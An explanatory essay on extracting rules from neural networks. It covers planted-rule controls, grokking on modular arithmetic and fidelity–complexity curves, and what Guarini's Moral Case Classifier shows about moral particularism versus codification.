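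Zhong and colleagues argue that most tools failed because they show which fields a model represents, not which ones it uses. A feature labelled "BMW brand" can be active whenever the car is a BMW, even if the brand has no effect on the decision. Knowing whether a field belonged to the hidden rule explained an extra 56% of the variation in RelP's scores, but only about 2% or less for the logit lens and sparse features. This is good evidence for the explanation as it applies to those tools. The analysis did not cover circuit tracing, which may also have failed because Zhong and colleagues had to cut its long output to about 200,000 tokens (words or parts of words).

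### What ten examples can reveal

The method missed the four-question rules, but ten random examples were too few to determine them fully. A tree with four questions has 16 branches. If all are equally common, a new case has a (15/16)¹⁰ = 52% chance of falling on a branch that none of the ten examples reached. Even someone who knew every question in the tree would have to guess the answer there, and would be right on about 74% of cases overall. The same calculation gives 87% for three questions, 97% for two and almost 100% for one. Reaching 95% with four questions would take about 36 random examples.

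GPT-5.1 also had to find the questions, which made its task harder. Zhong and colleagues compared it with a program that generated 200,000 decision trees, kept those that fitted all ten examples and let them vote on new cases. Even though this program searched only for rules of the right form, it scored just 58.2% on four-question trees, so the main problem was probably the shortage of examples, not a weakness of GPT-5.1. All methods improved as the number of examples rose towards 50, the most tested, whereas TREPAN uses at least 1,000 cases to choose each question.

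Some of the hidden rules were also simpler than their trees. Zhong and colleagues assigned the answers at the ends of the branches largely at random, so some questions made no difference. Wang and colleagues checked 80 of the car-buying models and found that a rule about a single field exactly reproduced ten of the 20 two-question trees and two of the 20 three-question trees.

For four-question trees, the best single-field rule matched 70.5% of cases on average, about ten percentage points more than the rules GPT-5.1 wrote with help from RelP. Wang and colleagues chose that rule using all 100 cases, so it would have been hard to find from ten cases. Still, the gap means the method missed good short approximations as well as the exact rules.

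The instructions may also have made the rules too short, since they asked GPT-5.1 to be concise and to use Occam's razor. An AI agent later spent about 25 hours developing 78 versions of the method and gained only one or two points over RelP. Its final version told GPT-5.1 to start with one or two fields. For a tree that depended on colour, horsepower and drivetrain, GPT-5.1's rule was "yes" for white cars with front-wheel drive and "no" for all others. This rule omitted horsepower and matched 75% of decisions.

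### A short rule that needs an enormous tree

More examples do not help if the extraction method searches for the wrong kind of rule. Modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, is a good example. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small network to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and subtract 113 if the total was 113 or more, so that 100 + 50 gives 37. After training on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, the network answered almost all the others correctly.

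We could describe this network with a decision tree whose questions each involve only one of the two numbers, such as "is a greater than 50?". Changing either number alone always changes the network's output, so an exact tree needs a separate leaf for each of the 12,769 pairs.

Allowing errors helps very little. If a leaf covers r values of a and s values of b, its answer can be right only once for each value of a and once for each value of b. It is therefore right for at most √(rs) of the leaf's rs pairs. The total over all L leaves is largest when they are the same size, which gives

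fidelity ≤ √L / 113

A tree with 100 leaves can match the network on at most 8.8% of pairs, and reaching 50% takes at least 3,193 leaves.

Nanda and colleagues instead found a compact formula by studying the network's weights and activity. The network represents numbers as points on circles, and its score for each possible answer c is approximately

score(c) = Σ αₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113), for k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52

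Here αₖ is the weight of each wave. Every cosine equals 1 when c is the correct answer, but a single wave barely separates that answer from some wrong ones. With k = 14, an answer that is 8 too high still scores 0.998. With all five waves weighted equally, that same answer scores only 1.4 out of 5. The formula accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Removing any of these five frequencies made the network's predictions clearly worse, but removing all the others did not.

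Later research has revised part of this account. Nanda and colleagues thought the network added the two numbers' angles. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, found that such networks first add the positions of the two points, and that the earlier mechanism does not arise naturally. A good fit alone could not have shown which mechanism was right, because in *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) the formula for each explained 81% of the variation in artificial outputs generated by the other. The circles themselves have held up better, and *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes them as a robust finding across studies of modular addition.

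For multiplication, listing the numbers in their usual order hid the pattern. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) reported that networks trained on modular multiplication used all frequencies equally, so they seemed to have no compact method like the one for addition. Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, instead ordered the numbers by their exponents as powers of 3. In arithmetic modulo 113, every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3, and multiplying two numbers adds their exponents, as in 3² × 3³ = 3⁵. In this order, only four frequencies stood out, and 496 of 512 hidden units responded mainly to a single frequency, compared with none in the usual order.

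The earlier measurements were correct, but the terms they used hid the rule. Nguyen knew which ordering to try from the mathematics of multiplication. Nobody has a comparable theory of moral judgment for choosing the right terms to describe a moral classifier.

### Networks with no short rule to find

Researchers also need networks on which extraction should fail, such as networks with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analyses found activity that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The paper lists many methods that similarly produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that automatic scores for descriptions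 of a network's features were similar for trained and randomised networks.

A network with random weights is not ideal for testing rule extraction, because it may give nearly every case the same answer, and a constant rule would then match it. Training a network on shuffled labels avoids this problem. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) used this method to test heat maps meant to show which parts of an image mattered to a classifier. Some of the heat maps for the network trained on shuffled labels looked convincing enough to mislead an analyst.

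For rules, we can calculate how unlikely a good match is to occur by chance. Suppose a network has memorised random yes-or-no verdicts on 1,000 cases. The chance that a particular rule matches at least 70% of them is less than e⁻⁸⁰, or about 1 in 2¹¹⁵. A rule written in 100 bits can hold about 15 conditions chosen from 50 yes-or-no features, and there are at most 2¹⁰⁰ such rules. The chance that any of them matches at least 70% of the verdicts is therefore less than 1 in 40,000.

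This calculation applies only to the memorised cases. The network also answers new cases, and a short rule might predict those answers. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports that networks trained on random labels still learn properties of their inputs. Researchers should therefore extract rules from half of the memorised cases and test them on the other half, where no method should do noticeably better than a constant rule.

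### Running both controls beside a moral classifier

Researchers could calibrate an extraction method for a moral classifier as follows:

1. Use the moral classifier's design, training method and cases for all the control networks, and change only the verdicts. Wang and colleagues retrained Pando models by another method with the same hidden rules. The logit lens improved most on the models that recovered the most general ability, so a tool can look worse than it is if training has damaged the control network.
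2. Plant rules of several lengths and forms, such as defaults with exceptions, M-of-N rules and points systems. Include a rule about a concept outside the extractor's vocabulary. If a language model writes or applies the extracted rules, some planted rules should contradict ordinary morality, so that it can't guess them from its own moral views.
3. Check that each network follows its planted rule on new cases, including the exceptions. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), researchers added captions such as "cab" to photographs, then tested the networks without captions to see whether they had relied on the words or the pictures. Check too whether a shorter rule would fit equally well.
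4. Train at least 20 networks on shuffled verdicts, keeping the proportion of each verdict the same.
5. Have someone who doesn't know which network is which run the extractor on all of them, with the same number of queries, size limit and instructions.
6. Record fidelity, the share of the planted rule recovered and any conditions wrongly added. *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification* (2025) reports both missing and excess rules for problems such as Monk2.
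7. If the extractor misses planted rules, increase the number of queries or allow other forms of rule, then test it again on new control networks. Do this before looking at the moral classifier's results.

Suppose the extractor recovers 18 of 20 planted rules with four conditions, but only 5 of 20 with eight conditions. The extractor is then a reasonable test for rules of about four conditions in the forms tried, but a poor test for longer rules. Even the four-condition result is imprecise, because it is compatible with a true success rate from 68% to 99%.

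The shuffled networks help to interpret a successful extraction. Suppose the rules extracted from the moral classifier beat a constant rule by 15 points, and none of the 20 shuffled networks gives a gain that large. The test proposed in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* then gives a p-value of 1/21, or about 4.8%, the lowest possible with 20 networks.

An extraction method that works on planted rules may still fail on a moral classifier. Zhong and colleagues don't claim that their models store decision trees internally, and they expect real models to be harder to audit. A rule that a network learned from people's verdicts could be harder to extract than a planted rule of the same length.

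The Moral Case Classifier is small, so these controls would take little compute. Researchers could relabel Guarini's cases according to a planted rule, train a copy of the network on the original training cases with their new labels, and check whether it follows the rule on the rest. If the copy can't learn even a one-condition rule from 59 cases, it can't serve as a control, and the researchers will need to write more cases.

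## Interpreting a fidelity–complexity curve

Once researchers have calibrated an extractor, they can run it on a moral classifier with several limits on the number of conditions. Plotting the best fidelity on unseen cases against this limit gives a fidelity–complexity curve. The curve's shape can help distinguish opaque from absent codification, but some of its properties are the same for every network.

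### What every curve has in common

Raising the limit on rule length can never lower the best achievable fidelity, though a measured curve may dip. The best short rules can therefore do no better than the best longer ones, whether or not the network itself follows explicit rules.

Any network with finitely many possible inputs has an exact set of rules, because we can list every input with the network's answer. Cases for the Moral Case Classifier vary in 16 binary features: whether Jack or Jill acts, whether the act is killing or allowing to die, and whether each of six motives and eight consequences is present. If every combination is allowed and the order of the phrases is fixed, there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 cases. With 16 conditions for each case, the full table has over a million conditions. We could write such a table for a network that follows one short principle or for one that answers at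 random.

How fast the curve rises on unseen cases, and where it levels off, indicate how well simple rules describe the network. The existence of a trade-off or of some exact rule set is not enough to show this. High points on the curve are better evidence than low ones. If a program finds 20 conditions that match the network on 97% of unseen cases, then rules that simple and accurate exist, within sampling error. But if it finds nothing above 67%, it may have missed better rules.

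### What each view predicts

Suppose the network follows a rule with 20 conditions, and the extractor can express and find it. Fidelity then reaches 100% by 20 conditions and stays there, as opaque codification predicts. The curve's shape before that point depends on the rule. If the verdict depends on whether an odd number of the 20 conditions hold, and each holds half the time independently of the others, rules that mention fewer than 20 of them do no better than chance. The curve then stays flat until it jumps at 20, so a flat start is not evidence against a code.

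If codification is absent, the curve should climb slowly in every vocabulary anyone tries. Adding exceptions will still raise fidelity on the cases used to write the rules, but most of the exceptions won't apply to new cases. The gap between fidelity on the original cases and fidelity on new ones shows how much of the rule set is memorised.

If a network follows defaults, the curve should rise quickly and then flatten, because the default settles most cases and the common exceptions settle most of the rest. The number of exceptions needed for high fidelity depends heavily on how fast the gains shrink. Suppose a default is right on 80% of cases. If the exceptions cover 10% of cases, then 5%, then 2.5% and so on, four exceptions leave 1.25% of cases unexplained, and eight, few enough for a person to learn, leave less than 0.1%. Now suppose the share each exception covers falls with the square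 of its rank, so the second covers a quarter as many cases as the first and the third a ninth. It then takes ten exceptions to get down to about 1.2%, and about 120, probably too many for a person to learn, to get down to 0.1%.

Philosophers disagree about this tail. *Is Moral Perception Essentially Rule-Governed?* (Tsu, 2020) discusses Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge's view that, because human minds are limited, people with practical wisdom could not reliably notice what matters unless the list of morally relevant features were finite and manageable. Tsu replies by trying to complete the rule for promises. Keeping a promise counts in an act's favour unless someone coerced you into making it, but a coerced promise not to harm the innocent still counts. A promise to kill a friend's enemy doesn't count, and neither does one the other person has asked you not to keep. Tsu grants that the list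 for promises may be finite, but doubts that anyone could manage it together with the lists for everything else.

Tsu's examples show that there are many exceptions, but not how often each arises, and this frequency determines the loss from stopping early. A particularist could fairly reply that a rare exception may matter as much as a common one. Researchers can account for this by plotting a second curve from a test set in which every known kind of exception is equally common.

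A quick rise in fidelity alone doesn't count against McDowell, who accepts that generalisations about conduct hold for the most part. On his view, some exceptions will remain however complex the rules become.

### Three invented curves

The figures below are invented. Each network classifies 60% of 2,000 unseen acts as permissible, so the rule "every act is permissible" has a fidelity of 60%.

| Conditions allowed | Network A | Network B | Network C |
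|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 78% | 64% | 85% |
| 20 | 97% | 67% | 92% |
| 100 | 98% | 73% | 95% |
| 500 | 98% | 81% | 96% |
| 500, on the cases used to write the rules | 99% | 99% | 99% |

For network A, increasing the number of conditions from five to 20 cuts disagreement from 22% of cases to 3%, and adding another 480 removes only one more percentage point. This is strong evidence against absent codification, provided that people can apply the 20 conditions. It is weaker evidence for opaque codification, since the network might reach the same verdicts in another way. The 60 cases that the short rules get wrong also need to be examined. If they have nothing in common, they may be quirks of training, but if most involve coerced promises, the code is missing a rule.

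Network B's curve is what we would expect if codification were absent. With 500 conditions, the rules still disagree with the network on 19% of cases, and the 99% score on familiar cases means that many of the exceptions are memorised. The last fivefold increase in length added eight percentage points to fidelity, and at that rate the rules would need 12,500 conditions to reach 97%. But fidelity also rises slowly when decision trees imitate a simple majority vote, so the curve is weak evidence of absent codification until researchers have tried other forms of rule.

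The rules for network C disagree with it on 15%, 8%, 5% and 4% of cases as the limit rises. Defaults with exceptions would produce this shape, and so would a points system with a few heavy weights and many light ones. To tell them apart, researchers can fit both forms under the same limit. If 20 conditions arranged as nested exceptions match the network on 98% of cases, while 20 conditions with points match it on only 92%, defaults describe the network better. The Moral Machine models also improved quickly and then hardly at all, but their scores measured accuracy, and disagreement among the players limits how accurate a model can be.

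### Other explanations of a poor curve

A curve like network B's has at least five explanations besides absent codification, and researchers can test each of them.

Low fidelity can come from the form of the rules rather than the complexity of the network. If a points system with 20 conditions reaches 95% fidelity and a tree of the same size reaches 67%, the tree was a poor form for describing that network. The curve should therefore show the best result at each size among trees, ordered lists, M-of-N rules, points systems and formulas. The final fidelity should be measured on cases that weren't used to choose the form.

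The vocabulary available to the rules can limit their fidelity. This limit can be calculated without extracting any rules, by grouping cases that are identical in every feature the rules may mention and checking whether the network treats them alike. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 cases fall into groups in which the network permits three acts for every one it forbids. Any rule in that vocabulary must treat all the cases in a group alike, so it will disagree with the network on at least 50 cases, and its fidelity cannot exceed 95%. Raising the limit requires adding a concept to the vocabulary. In an example from Guarini, a case of rape and a case of enslavement share no listed feature, but someone who has learned the word "autonomy" can see that both acts violate it.

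Researchers can test whether an extractor is weak by planting rules of known length in copies of the network and checking whether the extractor finds them. The Pando experiments show that recovery can fall quickly as rules get longer.

Many language models can answer the same question differently from one run to the next, which limits the fidelity any set of rules can reach. If a model gives its usual verdict 90% of the time on every case, two runs will agree on only 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of cases, and even perfect rules will match a single run on only 90%. Researchers can estimate this limit by repeating the questions. The Moral Case Classifier always gives the same answer to the same case, but it may have learned exceptions that are accidents of its training. Researchers can look for these by training several copies from different starting weights, since exceptions that appear in only one copy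 are probably accidents.

**Sampling.** A random sample of 1,000 cases has a 37% chance of missing an exception that affects one case in 1,000. If doubling the number of queries raises fidelity on unseen cases at the same size limit, the extractor had too few examples.

Ruling these out makes it more likely that no short code exists, but it is hard to rule out completely that the extractor had the wrong vocabulary. Suppose we start by thinking that a short code is as likely to exist as not, and that the extractor would find one 90% of the time if we had given it the right terms and forms. If we are sure that we did, a failed search raises the probability of no code from 50% to 91%. If we think there is only a 30% chance that we did, the extractor had a 27% chance of finding a code if one exists, and the failure raises the probability of no code to only 58%.

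### Guarini's test of Dancy's suggestion

Absent codification can be true of a network that judges well only if the network can learn from examples without picking up principles. Guarini reports that Dancy suggested neural networks might do this.

Guarini began testing this with a very small experiment, described in Wallach's *Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)* (2007). A network learned from 22 cases and then sorted another 38 fairly well. It could become biased for or against one sex unless the training set included the same acts by both Jack and Jill. It also couldn't state a principle or give a reason for its verdicts. Extracting rules would be useful even for a network this small, because a biased condition such as "if Jill is the killer" would be easy to spot in a list of rules.

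The Moral Case Classifier, a later network, learned much better when Guarini gave it a target verdict after every phrase instead of only at the end of the case. Some of its cases imitate a thought experiment by the philosopher Judith Thomson, in which you wake up connected to a violinist who needs your kidneys for nine months and will die if you disconnect. Thomson compared this to pregnancy after rape. Guarini labeled it permissible to let someone die to escape an imposed burden, but impermissible to kill for the same reason.

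The network's outputs matched those labels, even for the case in which Jill kills Jack to escape the burden, where the hidden units' activity was closer to the permissible group. Guarini thinks something similar may happen in people who condemn abortion after rape, accept disconnecting the violinist, and still feel that the two cases are alike.

Which group a case is nearer to depends on the distance measure. Guarini used Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a case is from a group's centre relative to how widely the group is spread in that direction. A case can therefore count as nearer to a scattered group even if the centre of a compact group is closer in a straight line. Guarini accepts that other measures might give different results.

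Two further tests don't depend on the measure. The network classified "Jill kills Jack" as impermissible, although its training included no case with so little detail. When Guarini replaced "kills" with an input that was absent from training and kept the freedom from a burden, the network classified the case as permissible. This suggests that, for the network, killing counts against an act and freedom from a burden counts for it.

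Guarini argues that treating killing-to-gain-freedom as one indivisible whole, as a determined holist could, would leave the arrangement of the cases unexplained. Along the main dimension of the hidden units' activity, cases with more features like killing and revenge generally lie further towards the impermissible side, and cases with more features like self-defence and relief of suffering generally lie further towards the permissible side. This is good evidence against indivisible wholes, though Dancy doesn't believe in them.

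Guarini also considers the view that features count for or against an act only in context. A network that worked this way would have to store every case separately, like the full table of 65,536 cases, and could not handle new ones. Dancy avoids this objection by allowing each feature to have a default direction that the context can reverse or cancel.

Guarini argues, against Dancy's version, that killing still counts against an act that is right overall. Imagine that a large man is stuck in the only exit from a cave, and the people inside can save themselves only by killing him. Killing him is much more like gravely wounding him to get out than like asking him to wriggle free. That would be hard to explain if saving everyone had cancelled the moral weight of the killing. The comparison is persuasive about this case, but one case can't show that reasons always keep their direction.

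The Moral Case Classifier is small enough for a more direct test. For each motive or consequence, there are 32,768 pairs of cases that differ only in whether it is present. Researchers could run all of them and check whether adding "in self-defence", for example, ever moves the output towards "impermissible". If it never does, a contributory standard describes that feature's effect on the output. If it sometimes does, the feature might have changed direction, or it might also strengthen something that counts the other way. Researchers could also fit a points system with one weight per feature and plot the whole fidelity–complexity curve.

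### Standards that people can use in reasoning

A contributory standard is useful to people only if they can keep its qualifications in mind. Guarini calls a claim or a list of conditions surveyable if someone can use it as a premise in practical reasoning. The qualifications include enabling conditions, which determine whether a feature counts at all, and amplifiers and attenuators, which change how much it counts. For example, planning a killing in advance makes it worse in a bank robbery, but careful planning may make killing less bad in a war of self-defence by keeping it under control.

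If the list of enabling conditions is too long to survey, nobody can state which way the feature counts, and Guarini thinks this threatens the standard's usefulness. A very long list of amplifiers is less of a problem, because "Killing counts against an act" is still a usable standard even if nobody can say how much it counts in every situation.

A network could have a handful of short, true standards, each of which always counts in the same direction but varies in strength in ways that no short list captures. Rules extracted from it would often give the wrong verdict when standards conflict, so the curve would look poor even though the pairs test would find few reversals. The network could not be codified in rules that settle the cases, but a person could still learn something general and correct about it. Guarini describes a similar middle position between generalism and particularism,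 but adds that there is no reason to think it true of the Moral Case Classifier in its present form.

### Whether the weights are a code

Churchland argues that the brain's trained connections store prototypes, or typical situations, and that the brain classifies a new situation by the prototype it fits best. A child who sees a classmate slip a banana out of someone else's lunch bag immediately sees a theft, but reinterprets it after learning that the banana had been stolen from the classmate earlier. Churchland thinks arguments about abortion work in a similar way. Each side cites a rule, but the real dispute is whether an early fetus is more like a person or a cluster of cells.

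Churchland's comparison with chess supports a narrower conclusion than he draws from it. In 1997 a computer applying explicit rules at enormous speed beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Churchland argues convincingly from the speed it needed that human players don't work this way. But the match also shows that rules can equal an expert's results without describing how the expert thinks. A fidelity–complexity curve addresses the separate question of whether short rules can do the same.

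Prototypes can also lead to short rules. Tsu is right that an either-or list of typical features can't explain why some members of a category are more typical than others, but an M-of-N rule can. The rule "at least three of these five features", for example, both classifies a case and shows how typical it is, because a case with all five is more typical than a case with three. If a network's prototypes involve only a few nameable features, the curve should level off early once the extractor can use M-of-N rules.

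A definition of codification should exclude the weights, even though a person could apply them with a pencil, doing more than a thousand multiplications for a six-phrase case in the Moral Case Classifier. If the weights counted as a codification, every skill of every finite brain would be codified in its connections, and McDowell and his opponents would have nothing left to disagree about. Weights also fail Guarini's test, because "The link from unit 3 to unit 17 has a weight of 0.4" is no use as a premise in an argument about whether Jill acted wrongly.

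The size of the network's weights provides a useful upper limit for rule complexity on the curve. A network with 800 weights, stored at eight bits each, takes up 6,400 bits. A condition that requires one of 50 yes-or-no features to be true or false takes about 6.6 bits to specify. A list of roughly 960 conditions is therefore as long as the network it describes, so a list must be shorter than that to summarize the network.

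### From the network to morality

Even a perfect set of rules for a network reveals something about morality only if the network's verdicts are a good guide to right and wrong. The Moral Case Classifier is a poor guide because the labels it learned from were already regular. Across training and testing, Guarini labelled all 37 cases of killing to escape an imposed burden impermissible and all 37 cases of allowing someone to die for the same reason permissible. A network that learns such labels may well fit a few standards even if real moral judgment fits none.

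Labels from many people avoid this problem but introduce others. Suppose short rules match a network on 98% of cases, and the network matches people's labels on 93%. The rules then match the labels on at least 91%. The remaining cases, at most 9%, could be careless answers, or they could be the subtle cases that particularists have in mind, which the network failed to learn. If no short rules match the network, that may be because it learned from people who disagree with one another. Morality itself might still follow a short principle, such as "do whatever produces the most happiness", which many people's judgments violate.

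A network can refute claims about what is possible. Guarini points out that "people can learn right from wrong without generalities" is partly an empirical claim. If a network judged new cases as well as thoughtful people do, and its curve stayed poor after every test, it would show that good judgment doesn't require a short code. It would not refute *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, which allows the pattern behind moral judgment to be very complex. If a network judged equally well and had a curve like network A's, it would show that a short code can reproduce good judgment, at least on the kinds of cases tested.

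The second network probably wouldn't change McDowell's mind. The rules have matched good judges' verdicts so far, just as the pupil's answers matched "add 2" up to 1000. But whether the next verdict is correct depends on how people with a proper upbringing would see the case, and neither the rules nor the network can settle that. He might add that the easy cases were never in dispute. *Virtue and reason III* (2019), a course handout on McDowell, sets out the argument from hard cases, where one person runs out of reasons and can only say "You just don't see it". If a code existed, such cases would only require more cleverness in applying it, so if they are really hard, moral reasoning must be something other than applying a code. A network gives a verdict on hard and easy cases alike, so high fidelity doesn't show that the hard ones follow a rule.

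A generalist can reply that this defence becomes too easy, because particularists can keep predicting that some future case will defeat the rules, however often the rules match good judges on new cases. McDowell's claim is more specific, and researchers could test it. He says that any code, applied mechanically, will sooner or later seem wrong to its own author. Particularists could write 500 cases designed to break the rules, and the people who wrote the rules, along with a panel of other judges, could give their verdicts before seeing what the rules imply. If the authors reject their own rules in 150 cases, McDowell's claim has strong support for that code. If they reject them in ten, and change their minds about as often when they judge the same cases a month later, the evidence favours the generalist for cases like these.
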